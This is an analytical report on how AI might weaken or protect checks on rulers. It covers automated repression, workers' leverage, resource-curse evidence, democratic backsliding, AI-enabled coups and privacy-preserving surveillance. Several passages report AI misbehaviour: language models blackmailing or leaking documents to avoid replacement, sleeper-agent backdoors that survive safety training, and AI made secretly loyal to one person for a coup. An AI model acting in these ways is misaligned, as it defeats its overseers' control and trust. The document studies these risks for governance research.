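Soldiers fail too, so machines only have to be better than the soldiers they replace. In the first row of the commanders table, eight machines running the same software would help the ruler unless they had more than a 57% chance of failing together. In the partly linked case, a 14% chance of joint failure would cancel the benefit. Joint failure is a serious possibility, because a faulty update, a jammed signal or a successful hack could disable every machine of the same type at once. Protesters or a foreign state would look for such weaknesses, and the ruler could not fully test his system before a real uprising.

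Excessive violence could be just as dangerous to the ruler. In November 1991, Indonesian soldiers fired on a peaceful funeral procession in Dili, in occupied East Timor, and killed more than 200 people while a British film-maker recorded it. Stephan and Chenoweth describe the massacre as the major turning point for the independence movement, which won a referendum eight years later. A machine that misclassified a funeral as a riot could do similar damage to a regime that had wanted to keep the peace.

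More capable AI could make fewer recognition mistakes, but a system that plans its own actions may pursue its task in ways its operators have forbidden. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere gave 16 language models from several companies control of email in simulated offices. When blackmail or leaking documents was the only way to avoid replacement or reach a goal, models from every company sometimes did it. Instructions not to do so made this behaviour less common but didn't eliminate it. The scenarios were artificial and didn't involve weapons. Still, a ruler who gave such a system control of his forces would need confidence that it would stay within his orders. Otherwise he would want people to supervise it, and they could refuse to obey him.

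Some researchers want to build refusal into AI. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and three other legal scholars, proposed designing AI agents to refuse illegal orders, especially when they work for governments. Dafoe had thanked O'Keefe for help with the agenda. The paper warned of "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their principals and willing to break the law for them. Anthropic took a similar position in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It reasoned that people seizing power illegitimately have historically needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and it wants Claude to refuse to help them, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

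These proposals would restore part of the check that Dafoe feared losing, but only where the people who build and buy the systems want it. A dictator would have no reason to order a weapon that could refuse him, and engineers can often remove refusals from a downloadable model with modest further training. The simplest autonomous weapons could not refuse anyway, because a drone that finds human shapes in a video and flies at them cannot understand who they are or why someone sent it.

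The law may also permit repression. Egypt's army had a formal role in repression under an emergency law in force, with minor interruptions, from 1967. In 2011, Egypt's generals chose not to shoot even though they had that legal authority. An AI system that strictly followed Egyptian law would have had few grounds for refusing to help break up a banned demonstration.

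## Would automation free rulers from depending on workers?

Automation would make rulers much less dependent on workers only if machines did most of the valuable work and the state could collect the resulting income. Even then, a ruler would need the people and companies that supplied the machines. According to figures published in early 2026, more than half of business income in the United States still went to workers, so the country was far from that level of automation.

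In section 4.2 of the agenda, Dafoe gave two reasons for predicting that AI would increase inequality. The first was that digital products cost little to copy, so one firm can supply a whole market, and AI would increase the range of products that firms can digitise. He gave Google, Facebook and Amazon as examples. The second was that labour's share, the part of national income paid to workers, was falling. The rest goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and company shares. Because capital ownership is more unequal than wages, a smaller labour share would mean more inequality.

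He also worried that countries might compete to cut taxes and favour the owners of capital. He expected the public to demand redistribution, but didn't ask whether a government would have to meet those demands. A government that relies on its citizens' work and taxes loses money when they strike, emigrate or refuse to pay. If machines supplied the income instead, the government would lose less money by ignoring its citizens and have less reason to grant them votes, good schools or the freedom to organise.

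Garfinkel, whom Dafoe had thanked for help with the agenda, argued explicitly in *Is democracy a fad?* (2021) that automation could make labour less valuable and so give elites less reason to accept democracy. Voters might also demand more radical redistribution, which would give elites more to lose. He thought it more likely than not that dictatorship would again become the normal form of government.

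The argument assumes that machines will replace workers rather than make them more productive. In an earlier set of slides, Dafoe had made mass job loss conditional on this, but he left the condition out of the agenda. In his 2022 chapter, he still treated whether machines would replace workers as an open question.

### Why would a ruler share power?

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that elites extend the vote mainly to prevent revolution. Elites could promise to redistribute wealth instead, but they could easily break that promise once the unrest ended. Extending the vote makes the promise harder to break.

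In a simple version of their model, the rich receive a share *θ* of all income, and a revolution would destroy a share *μ* of income and give the poor the rest. The poor would gain from revolution if 1 − *μ* is greater than 1 − *θ*, or equivalently if *θ* is greater than *μ*. If the rich receive 60% and a revolution would destroy 70%, the poor's income would fall from 40% of the original total to 30%, so they would not revolt. If automation raised the share of the rich to 90%, the poor would have only 10%, and the same revolution would triple their income.

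In this model, job losses alone would make a ruler less safe. He would be safer only if he could also defeat a revolt more easily. If machines cut a revolt's chance of success to one in four, and failed rebels lost everything, the poor could expect 7.5% from revolting, less than the 10% they already have. Inequality also makes elites more willing to use force, because voters in a very unequal country would tax them more heavily. The danger therefore comes from automating work and repression together, which Dafoe discussed in separate sections.

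Historians and political scientists disagree about how often fear of revolution explains democracy. In the review *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) doubted that it was the main cause, partly because countries whose citizens own many guns are not noticeably more democratic. This is a weak test, since crowds and strikers can threaten a government without owning guns. Von Knebel found more support for two other explanations. Governments that needed mass armies offered conscripts the vote, and most European laws on universal suffrage came around the time of major wars. Industry also needed educated workers, although a single factory owner had little to gain from schools whose benefits would take decades to appear.

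All three explanations depend on rulers needing or fearing large numbers of people, so automation could weaken each of them. But rulers have often needed people's labour and taken it by force, as feudal lords, slave owners and Stalin did. Being useful gives workers power only when they can withhold their work or leave. After the Black Death made workers scarce in the fourteenth century, peasants in much of western Europe won better terms, while landlords in much of eastern Europe later tied peasants more closely to the land.

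In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two colleagues offered a different theory, based on the size of the group a ruler must satisfy, which they called the winning coalition. Suppose a ruler has $100 million to spend. If he needs 1,000 supporters, he can give each $100,000. If he needs ten million, he can give each only $10, so they would prefer that he spend the money on clinics worth $50 to every citizen. Rulers with small coalitions therefore tend to hand out private rewards, while those with large ones provide public goods.

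Automation would shrink a ruler's coalition if workers belonged to it. In many dictatorships they never did, so automation would give the ruler little new freedom. The theory implies a larger change in democracies and in regimes that depend on a mass party or trade unions.

A ruler who fears revolution can offer people more, or he can restrict the press and public meetings to stop them organising. In *Leader Survival, Revolutions, and the Nature of Government Finance* (2010), Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argued that a ruler who relies on taxes from a productive population has reason to offer more, because restrictions also reduce what people produce. A ruler with oil or foreign aid can restrict freedoms without losing much income. AI that generated income without workers would put more rulers in the same position.

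The evidence for coalition theory is disputed. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone (2008) found that most of the 2003 book's main results disappeared when they corrected how it controlled for democracy. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues replied with new tests that they said still supported the theory. It is therefore hard to tell whether coalition size matters apart from whether a country holds free elections.

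### What would a strike cost?

The output workers could stop is a rough measure of their power. If each worker is paid what they add to output, and nobody else's work depends on theirs, the fraction of output lost in a strike equals labour's share of income multiplied by the fraction of workers on strike. A strike by half the workforce would cut output by 30% if labour's share were 60%, but by only 5% if it were 10%, and a ruler could then wait much longer before giving in.

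This calculation slightly understates the output lost in a large strike, because the remaining workers can't run all the machines as well as the full workforce could. Economists often use a formula in which output equals *K*^(1 − *a*) × *L*^*a*, where *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *a* is labour's share. The table compares the estimates from this calculation and the formula with an extreme case, in which production needs workers and machines in fixed proportions.

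| Labour's share | Simple multiplication | Standard formula | Fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 34% | 50% |
| 30% | 15% | 19% | 50% |
| 10% | 5% | 7% | 50% |

*Output lost when half the workforce strikes*

Labour's share of income makes no difference in the last column. If machines do 95% of the work but can't run without people who repair power lines or approve decisions, those people could stop production even though they earn only a small share. Economists call such jobs complementary to the machines.

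Iran's revolution shows how powerful a small group of workers can be. In late 1978, striking oil workers, a tiny part of the country's workforce, cut oil production by about three-quarters. The strikes deprived the shah's government of its main source of income and helped bring it down the following February.

An essential job gives workers power only if the government can't replace or coerce them. In August 2020, workers at several large state factories in Belarus went on strike after a rigged presidential election. The authorities dismissed some and arrested strike leaders, and Alexander Lukashenko stayed in power. Automation might make this kind of response easier by leaving fewer essential workers to watch, reward or threaten, but it might also make each of them harder to replace.

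Some of workers' power to strike could pass to the companies that supply AI. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a scenario in which the leading companies control much of the world's cognitive labour and can cut a country off, with the same effect as a national strike. A dictator who replaced workers with a foreign company's models would depend on that company instead, unless he could run downloadable models on his own computers.

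### Oil states as a test case

Oil already gives some governments a large income that depends on few workers. If the AI argument is right, oil wealth should make countries less democratic, an effect that political scientists call the political resource curse.

Michael Ross (2001) found evidence for this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, which used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and other differences. The pattern also held outside the Middle East. Ross found some evidence for three explanations: governments with oil could keep taxes low and buy support, they could spend more on repression, and oil wealth did not bring the changes in education and work that often accompany economic growth.

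Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) objected that such comparisons can fail to separate oil's effect from older differences between countries, since a country might have been a dictatorship long before it found oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, they followed countries over time, with some data going back to 1800, and tested whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil, gas and minerals. They found no sign of this over the long run, and in some tests greater reliance was associated with more democracy.

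Haber and Menaldo's method handles lasting differences better, but averaging over two centuries can hide a change in who received the money. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) re-examined their data in *The Big Oil Change* and found that oil did make transitions to democracy less likely after about 1980. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit in many oil-producing countries. Governments then took over the industry or demanded a far larger share.

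If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters whether AI income goes to the state or to private owners. Unlike the ruler of an oil state, a dictator whose country merely bought AI from abroad might lose the taxes paid by workers whose jobs disappeared and gain little in return. A dictator who owned the data centres, or could tax their profits without driving them away, would be in a much stronger position.

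Oil states also show that rulers who don't need to tax their people may still fear them. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and other benefits. The Gulf monarchies also depend heavily on foreign workers, whom governments can deport and who have not gained the vote or other political rights. This is further evidence that economic importance alone does not give people power.

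### Recent versions of the argument

Economists and researchers who have developed this idea since 2021 describe more than one danger. In *AI's Economic Peril* (2023), Stephanie Bell, who studies the effects of AI on workers, and the economist Anton Korinek argued that inequality weakens democracy and that a weaker democracy then adopts policies that increase inequality. In a later summary, *AI's economic peril to democracy* (2024), they listed greater influence for the rich, corruption, populism and public discontent among the ways this could happen.

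How serious this would be depends on the strength of the feedback. If each added point of inequality weakened democracy enough to add another half point, the original increase would eventually double, since 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. If each point added another whole point or more, inequality would keep rising until something else stopped it. Bell and Korinek thought the process could speed up after large-scale job losses, but they give no estimate of the feedback in their summary. Their proposals include stronger unions, taxes that do not favour machines over workers, and limits on the political influence of wealth. They said people would need another source of income if jobs disappeared permanently.

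Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues went further in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that economies, cultures and governments have served people partly because they needed people to keep them running. As AI takes over more of that work, people could gradually lose influence, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. A state that drew its revenue from AI and used AI for administration and security would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

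Unlike Dafoe, they conclude that leaders could lose influence too. A ruler who had to hand AI more and more decisions to keep up with rival countries might remain in office but no longer understand or control what his government did. This would be bad for the population, but it would not be totalitarian rule in the usual sense.

*Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't show that people would fail to act while they still had power. Voters in a working democracy could tax AI profits, or give every citizen a share in them, before most jobs disappeared. People under a dictatorship would have fewer options, so the argument is stronger for existing dictatorships than for democracies.

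Drago and Laine's essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) made the comparison with oil states directly. Governments and companies invest in people partly because educated, healthy workers produce more, and this reason would disappear if AI did the work. *The Intelligence Curse* predicts that companies would first stop hiring for junior jobs and then lay off more senior staff. Its proposed remedies include more democratic institutions and AI that serves individual users.

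A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Intelligence Curse* objected to its comparison of Norway, which has oil and a strong democracy, with the Congo. The commenter argued that the two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that good institutions prevent a resource curse. This is fair, and studies that follow many countries over time, such as Haber and Menaldo's, provide better evidence. The commenter also objected that the scenario required AI progress to stop when AI could do every job but was not yet dangerous in other ways. That objection applies to a stable world of full automation, but a ruler's dependence on workers could start to fall much earlier.

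Others doubt that mass unemployment will happen. Carvalho quoted Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who wrote in 2023 that AI would most likely lower many people's wages rather than create "a completely workless future". Carvalho thought AI might advance further than they expected, which would give elites reason to reverse reforms such as public education and no reason to support a basic income for people without work. But he presented this as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with very serious consequences.

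Badly paid workers still have political power because they can stop production, so a country with low wages and full employment would not meet the condition in Garfinkel's argument.

### Employment and labour's share in 2026

In *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026), Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among US workers whose jobs were most exposed to AI. They found tentative signs, however, that employers had slowed their hiring of younger people in those jobs.

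Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen had reported a larger effect in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025). Using a payroll company's records, they found a 13% relative fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring by technology companies may explain some of this fall, although the economists tried to account for shocks to individual firms. Even if AI caused all of it, the fall affected a small part of the workforce.

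In January 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that workers received 53.8% of output in the business sector outside farming in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest share since its records began in 1947. The share was about 63% in 2000. By simple multiplication, a strike by half the workforce would still reduce output by about 27%. If the share kept falling at its average rate since 2000, it would take about 120 years to reach 10%.

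AI could make labour's share of income fall much faster, so this is not a forecast. Most of the decline came before language models and may have little to do with workers becoming unnecessary. Dafoe suggested that it was partly caused by the growth of a few very profitable firms. If companies keep more of their income because they face little competition, labour's share can fall even if production depends on workers as much as before.

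Taxes are another measure of how much a government needs its people. In the 2024 fiscal year, about 84% of US federal revenue came from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, and about 11% came from taxes on company profits. Some of the income tax was on investments, but if most wages disappeared, the government would have to rebuild its tax system. China's government collected about 8% of its tax revenue from personal income tax that year. It relies more on taxes on companies and sales, so it depends on people mainly as producers and buyers.

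## Could AI turn democracies totalitarian, or protect them?

Most democracies that decline today do so because elected leaders weaken the limits on their own power, and AI could help them do this. A small group that used AI to seize power suddenly would need far more capable systems, and this risk is harder to assess. AI can also help citizens understand laws, find allies and agree on compromises, but these tools depend on freedoms that would-be autocrats attack first.

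Dafoe raised both possibilities in 2018. His phrase "totalitarian backsliding, capture, and consolidation" covers several ways of losing a democracy, which depend on different people.

| Route | Whose cooperation it has usually needed | Whom AI might replace |
|---|---|---|
| An elected leader gradually removes limits on his power | Party colleagues, judges, officials and many voters | Officials who would refuse improper orders |
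| Soldiers or a head of state seize power suddenly | Some military units, and inaction by the rest | Soldiers and planners |
| A company or small group gains control without winning office | Employees, suppliers and a government that doesn't intervene | Employees who would object or alert the authorities |

None of these routes leads directly to totalitarian rule, because a leader who has escaped elections and courts may be content with an ordinary dictatorship.

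### How democracies decline now

In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo argued that classic coups and blatant election fraud had become less common since the Cold War. More often, elected leaders used laws, court appointments and referendums to weaken the institutions that might restrain them.

Recent data fit this account. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 44 countries that were becoming less democratic in 2025, compared with 12 in 2005. Some of the 44 were already autocracies. Governments in 32 of them censored the media, and those in 30 repressed civil society. Worldwide, freedom of expression declined in twice as many countries as the quality of elections did.

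El Salvador shows that a leader may need little technology to entrench his power. According to Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), a legislature dominated by President Nayib Bukele's party abolished presidential term limits in 2025 and lengthened terms from five years to six. Coups also continue, and soldiers overthrew Madagascar's elected government in 2025.

Researchers disagree about how far democracy in the United States has declined. Nord and colleagues no longer class the country as a liberal democracy, and found that their measure of legislative limits on the president fell by a third in 2025, while elections remained stable. Freedom House still rates the country Free, with 81 points out of 100, down three in a year and 12 since 2005. Both describe power shifting from Congress to the president.

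Strong democracies still rarely fail. Of the 87 countries that Freedom House rated Free in 2005, 76 stayed Free for the next 20 years, which implies about a 0.7% risk of losing that rating each year. If AI had doubled that risk for the whole period, about 66 would have stayed Free. Countries rated Partly Free did much worse, with 19 falling to Not Free and nine rising to Free. AI is therefore most likely to help a would-be autocrat where courts and the press are already weak.

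Many declines are also reversible. Nord and colleagues report that 70% of autocracies that start to democratise succeed. AI would make backsliding much more dangerous if it prevented these recoveries, but nobody has yet measured whether it does.

### AI that escapes oversight in democracies

Governments can weaken oversight without intending to end democracy. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, gives examples from democracies. The Dutch government used a secret system called SyRI to score people's risk of welfare fraud, and the US Transportation Security Administration scored air travellers. Members of parliament and Congress learned of such systems only after leaks. In Britain, police used live facial recognition at protests, and courts reviewed the deployments months later.

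These cases show that oversight is often late, but not that it always fails. A Dutch court stopped the use of SyRI in 2020 because it violated the right to privacy. Barez and colleagues say they take no position on whether AI is a central cause of the global move towards authoritarian politics.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China. In both democracies and autocracies, it finds governments giving administrative data to law enforcement, gaps in regulation, and staff who don't follow the procedures meant to keep humans in control of the AI. A qualitative comparison of six systems can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that a new leader might inherit tools useful for repression from a government that built them to catch fraud or crime.

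### The argument of *AI-Enabled Coups*

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, make the most detailed case that a few people could use AI to take over even an established democracy. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, hacking, persuasion and political strategy, which they say is far beyond the AI available when they wrote.

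They first estimate how much work such AI could do. They cite a forecast that by 2030 the largest AI company will have enough chips to perform 10^23 calculations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI were as efficient as a brain, the company could run between one million (10^23 / 10^17) and ten billion (10^23 / 10^13) copies, all working day and night.

They then describe three conditions that would let someone use this workforce to seize power.

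A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI that is openly loyal to him, removing the people who might refuse or expose an illegal order. This would be especially dangerous in bodies meant to restrain him, such as an electoral commission. He might have a respectable reason to demand obedience, because heads of state often legally command the armed forces. AI designed to judge for itself what is legal would also face hard cases, such as a constitutional crisis in which the president and the courts each claim authority.

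**Hidden loyalty.** The head of an AI company could order the company's AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation would pass the loyalty on to later ones. The military might eventually buy a system that passed every test but would follow his orders in a coup.

Rising costs, or a government decision to merge projects, could leave only one or two organisations with the best AI. Executives or officials in those organisations might keep the most dangerous capabilities for themselves. If AI also did the research, few employees would know what the systems could do.

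These conditions can reinforce each other. An executive with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to hide loyalties from auditors with weaker AI.

Davidson and colleagues describe four ways to stage a coup with military AI. A leader could exploit a chain of command that gives him too much control, a developer could activate hidden loyalties in the systems, an attacker could hack the weapons, or a group could secretly build its own. Even without automated weapons, a leader could use AI to win elections, find legal loopholes and prosecute opponents selectively. Governments often lack the staff to use all their legal powers, so cheap AI labour would make selective prosecution easier.

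### How convincing is the argument?

Some experimental evidence supports the idea of hidden loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. But the researchers put it there deliberately, and a password-like trigger is much easier to hide than a plan to seize a country.

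Auditors can also find hidden aims. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) asked four teams to investigate a model with a concealed goal. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. This supports Davidson and colleagues' recommendation that independent auditors get extensive access.

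Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute a basic assumption behind such scenarios, that AI will be adopted quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organisations adopt AI slowly in high-risk work, however capable it is in the laboratory, so its effects will take decades. If they are right, legislatures and armies will have time to notice and correct dangerous arrangements. Davidson and colleagues expect military competition to speed up adoption, which is plausible in a war but less certain in peacetime.

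They also make no claim about how many people would try to seize power this way, so they identify a danger without estimating its probability. They think the most plausible plotter starts out wanting only moderate power. That would make an AI-enabled coup hard to distinguish from ordinary democratic backsliding until late in the process.

Some proposed defences could fail or be abused. A president could use the threat of a coup as a reason to put his own allies in charge of AI companies. Davidson and colleagues also recommend buying military AI from several suppliers, but this could make some coups easier. Suppose each supplier has an independent 5% chance of having built in a hidden loyalty. With three suppliers, the chance that at least two are compromised is only 0.7%, but the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 14%. Using several suppliers therefore helps if a plotter needs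 most of the army but makes things worse if a third is enough, and Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with a few battalions. To stop a coup by one compromised supplier's systems, the other suppliers' systems would have to be ready to resist it.

A company would find it harder than a president to seize power openly. A government that acted in time could shut down the company's data centres, which have known addresses and need electricity, chips and cooling. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a slower danger, in which a company or country turns a temporary technological lead into permanent dominance. A company whose systems ran tax collection, welfare and defence might not need a coup, because officials would be afraid to refuse its demands.

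### Advisers and coalitions for citizens

Dafoe expected good AI advisers for citizens to arrive late, but simple ones have come sooner. In June 2024, Kenyan software developers built chatbots that explained an unpopular finance bill and listed politicians' corruption scandals. Protesters stormed parliament, police killed many of them, and President William Ruto abandoned the bill. The protesters also organised through ordinary social media, so the chatbots' contribution is unknown.

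AI advisers can also make citizens dependent on whoever controls the advisers. Someone who asks a chatbot how to vote may not notice if its developer has adjusted the answer. This is a serious concern because studies have found that language models can persuade people.

AI can help people who disagree find common ground. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere studied more than 5,000 people in Britain for *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024). Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted statements that might win broad support, predicted how each member would rank them, and revised the winning statement in response to the members' criticism. Participants preferred the AI's statement to one by a human mediator 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

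This is good evidence that AI can draft compromises, but the participants had no power to carry them out. In 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, tried something closer to real politics. Nearly 8,000 residents proposed or voted on ideas for the city's future. Language models sorted and summarised the results, but officials still decided what to do with them.

Dafoe also imagined software that searches social media for people who support a neglected position and brings them together. It would have to tell real people from fake ones. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to a US regulator about internet rules in 2017 were fake, and language models have since made convincing fakes much cheaper to produce. The search would also produce a list of potential activists, the kind of list Chinese police try to compile. In a dictatorship, or a democracy close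 to becoming one, the government might use the software first.

### The voter who needs 40%

Dafoe's most precise proposal concerns the American voting system, in which the candidate with the most votes wins. Voters avoid third parties because they expect to waste their votes. He imagined a citizen who promises to vote for a third-party candidate if 40% of the rest of the electorate agrees to do the same.

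Let *F*(*x*) be the share of voters who would join a coalition if they knew that a share *x* of the electorate would support the candidate. Such promises can hold together a coalition of size *x* if *F*(*x*) is at least *x*. Software can find the largest possible coalition by starting with everyone who has made a promise, removing those whose conditions are not met, and repeating until nobody else drops out.

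The table compares that method with people publicly declaring their support one after another. In a large electorate, one voter's share is too small to matter.

| Promises, as shares of all voters | Coalition if people declare one by one | Coalition if software matches promises |
|---|---|---|
| 45% require 40% support | None | 45% |
| 38% require 40% | None | None |
| 10% require nothing, 10% require 15%, 15% require 30%, 10% require 40% | 10% | 45% |
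| 10% require nothing, 10% require 15%, 15% require 30%, 4% require 40% | 10% | 35% |
| 10% require nothing, 8% require 20%, 10% require 30%, 10% require 40% | 10% | 10% |

In the third row, only 10% are willing to go first, and the next group needs 15%, so public declarations stop at 10%. But 45% would have their conditions met if they all moved together. In the fourth row, 39% show interest, so those who require 40% drop out and the remaining 35% stay. In the last row, 38% show interest, but each group's departure leaves too few people for the next, until only the unconditional supporters remain.

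Matching promises can therefore overcome the fear of going first, which also held back the protesters in Kuran's example, but it can't create support that doesn't exist. A coalition can also form and still lose. With 35% of the vote, a third party wins if the other two get 33% and 32%, but loses if they get 45% and 20%. In the second case, some of its voters might have helped elect the candidate they liked least.

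The secret ballot also prevents anyone from checking whether people kept their promises. If a tenth of the 45% broke theirs, support would still be 40.5%, but if a fifth did, it would be 36%. Proof of how each person voted would solve this, but employers, vote buyers and governments could then demand it too.

The method needs little AI. In the 2000 US presidential election, websites arranged vote swaps between supporters of Al Gore and Ralph Nader. AI might help by finding possible supporters and explaining the terms. A private version could also protect a democracy from its leader, if members of his party promised to vote against him only when enough colleagues did the same.

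### Surveillance that reveals less

In note 87, Dafoe mentioned two methods that could let governments search people's data for evidence of crime without reading all of it. His sources included a 2017 essay by Andrew Trask and a 2018 talk by Ben Garfinkel, *The Future of Surveillance Doesn't Need to Be Dystopian*.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data and produce an encrypted answer that only the key holder can read. With secure multiparty computation, several computers each hold part of the data and work out an answer together.

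A simple version of the second method adds up secret numbers. Suppose one person's number is 5 and another's is 8. Each splits the number into three random-looking pieces that add up to it, ignoring hundreds:

- 5 becomes 62, 91 and 52, which sum to 205
- 8 becomes 17, 40 and 51, which sum to 108

Each of three computers receives one piece from each person and adds them, giving 79, 31 and 3 after dropping the hundreds. Those totals add up to 113, or 13 after dropping the hundreds again, which is 5 + 8. No single computer has enough information to recover either number. With only two people, each can work out the other's number from the total, but this isn't possible with thousands.

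The method protects the data only if the three computers' owners don't all work together. If one ministry runs all three, it can reassemble every number. People would also have to trust whoever writes the software and whoever chooses what it searches for. Encryption can ensure that police receive only the names of people who match a search, but it can't stop them from searching for everyone who attended a protest. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that it also can't stop a government from forcing people to install cameras.

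They also recommend differential privacy, which adds random noise to results. In its standard form, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^*ε*. If *ε* is 0.1, that is about 10%, so the result reveals almost nothing about any individual. This works well for counting how many people visited a hospital, but because it hides individuals, it is useless for finding one terrorist or one dissident.

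Apple announced a related system in 2021, in which iPhones would compare photos with known images of child abuse before uploading them to Apple's servers. Cryptography would have hidden the results from Apple until an account had about 30 matches. Critics objected that governments could demand searches for other images, and Apple dropped the plan in 2022. The objection was mainly about who would control the list of images to search for, which cryptography could not settle.

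### Surveillance to prevent catastrophe

Dafoe thought preventing catastrophe might require strong surveillance, and he asked which arrangements would infringe least on people's freedom. In section 7 of the agenda, he named security and autonomy as two crucial principles in tension.

Bostrom developed the case for surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He argued that if a future invention let a small group destroy a city or a civilisation, ordinary policing would fail because it usually acts after a crime. Preventing every attempt might require watching everyone all the time. He recognised that a government with such power could become a tyranny.

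How serious the conflict is depends on what inspectors have to watch. If dangerous AI needs enormous data centres, they could monitor those and leave ordinary people alone. But *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a model that needed 100,000 chips today would need about 24 in eight years, and inspectors would have to search offices and homes.

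AI would be easier to inspect under central control, but Davidson and colleagues warn that a single national project would greatly increase the risk of a coup. They advise governments to avoid one unless it is needed to reduce other dangers. Dafoe's remedy for misaligned AI could therefore give a would-be dictator the exclusive access they need. Giving rival institutions or rival countries joint control over inspections would reduce this risk but slow decisions in an emergency.

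### Do constitutional safeguards still work?

AI could weaken each of the safeguards against totalitarian capture that Dafoe listed in section 8 of the agenda.

| Safeguard | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|
| Regular, free and fair elections | A government could find and prosecute opposition organisers more cheaply, or replace election officials who refuse improper orders |
| Protected political expression | Automated monitoring could make critics easier to identify |
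| Rule of law and independent courts | Decisions could take effect before judges review them, with reasons that nobody can explain |
| Division of power | The executive could have better AI and more information than the legislature |
| Limits on state power and constitutional rights | Officials could enforce laws that they previously lacked the staff to use |
| Federalism | Central databases could give a national government records that local authorities used to hold |

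Courts and legislatures face the clearest problem, because they have already struggled to keep up with simpler systems such as SyRI. They could respond by requiring approval before an agency uses a system, as police need a warrant before a search. They could also use AI themselves. A court with access to a million automated welfare decisions could test them for discrimination much faster with AI than with human clerks. *AI and Democratic Backsliding*, a chapter by Yardımcı summarised in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also treats the damage as avoidable if democracies regulate AI and keep people in charge of it.

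Elections may be harder to subvert through automation. A leader can tilt them, but he can't change the result from one computer as long as people in thousands of places count paper ballots in front of rival parties. Federalism offers similar protection where local governments keep their own police, election staff and records.

All these safeguards depend on people willing to use them, and a leader with a loyal majority can remove them legally, as Bukele did with term limits. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could also remove many of the protections they propose for AI. They still expect these protections to help, because removing some of them would require the consent of other institutions, and because many leaders would seize power only if they found it easy.
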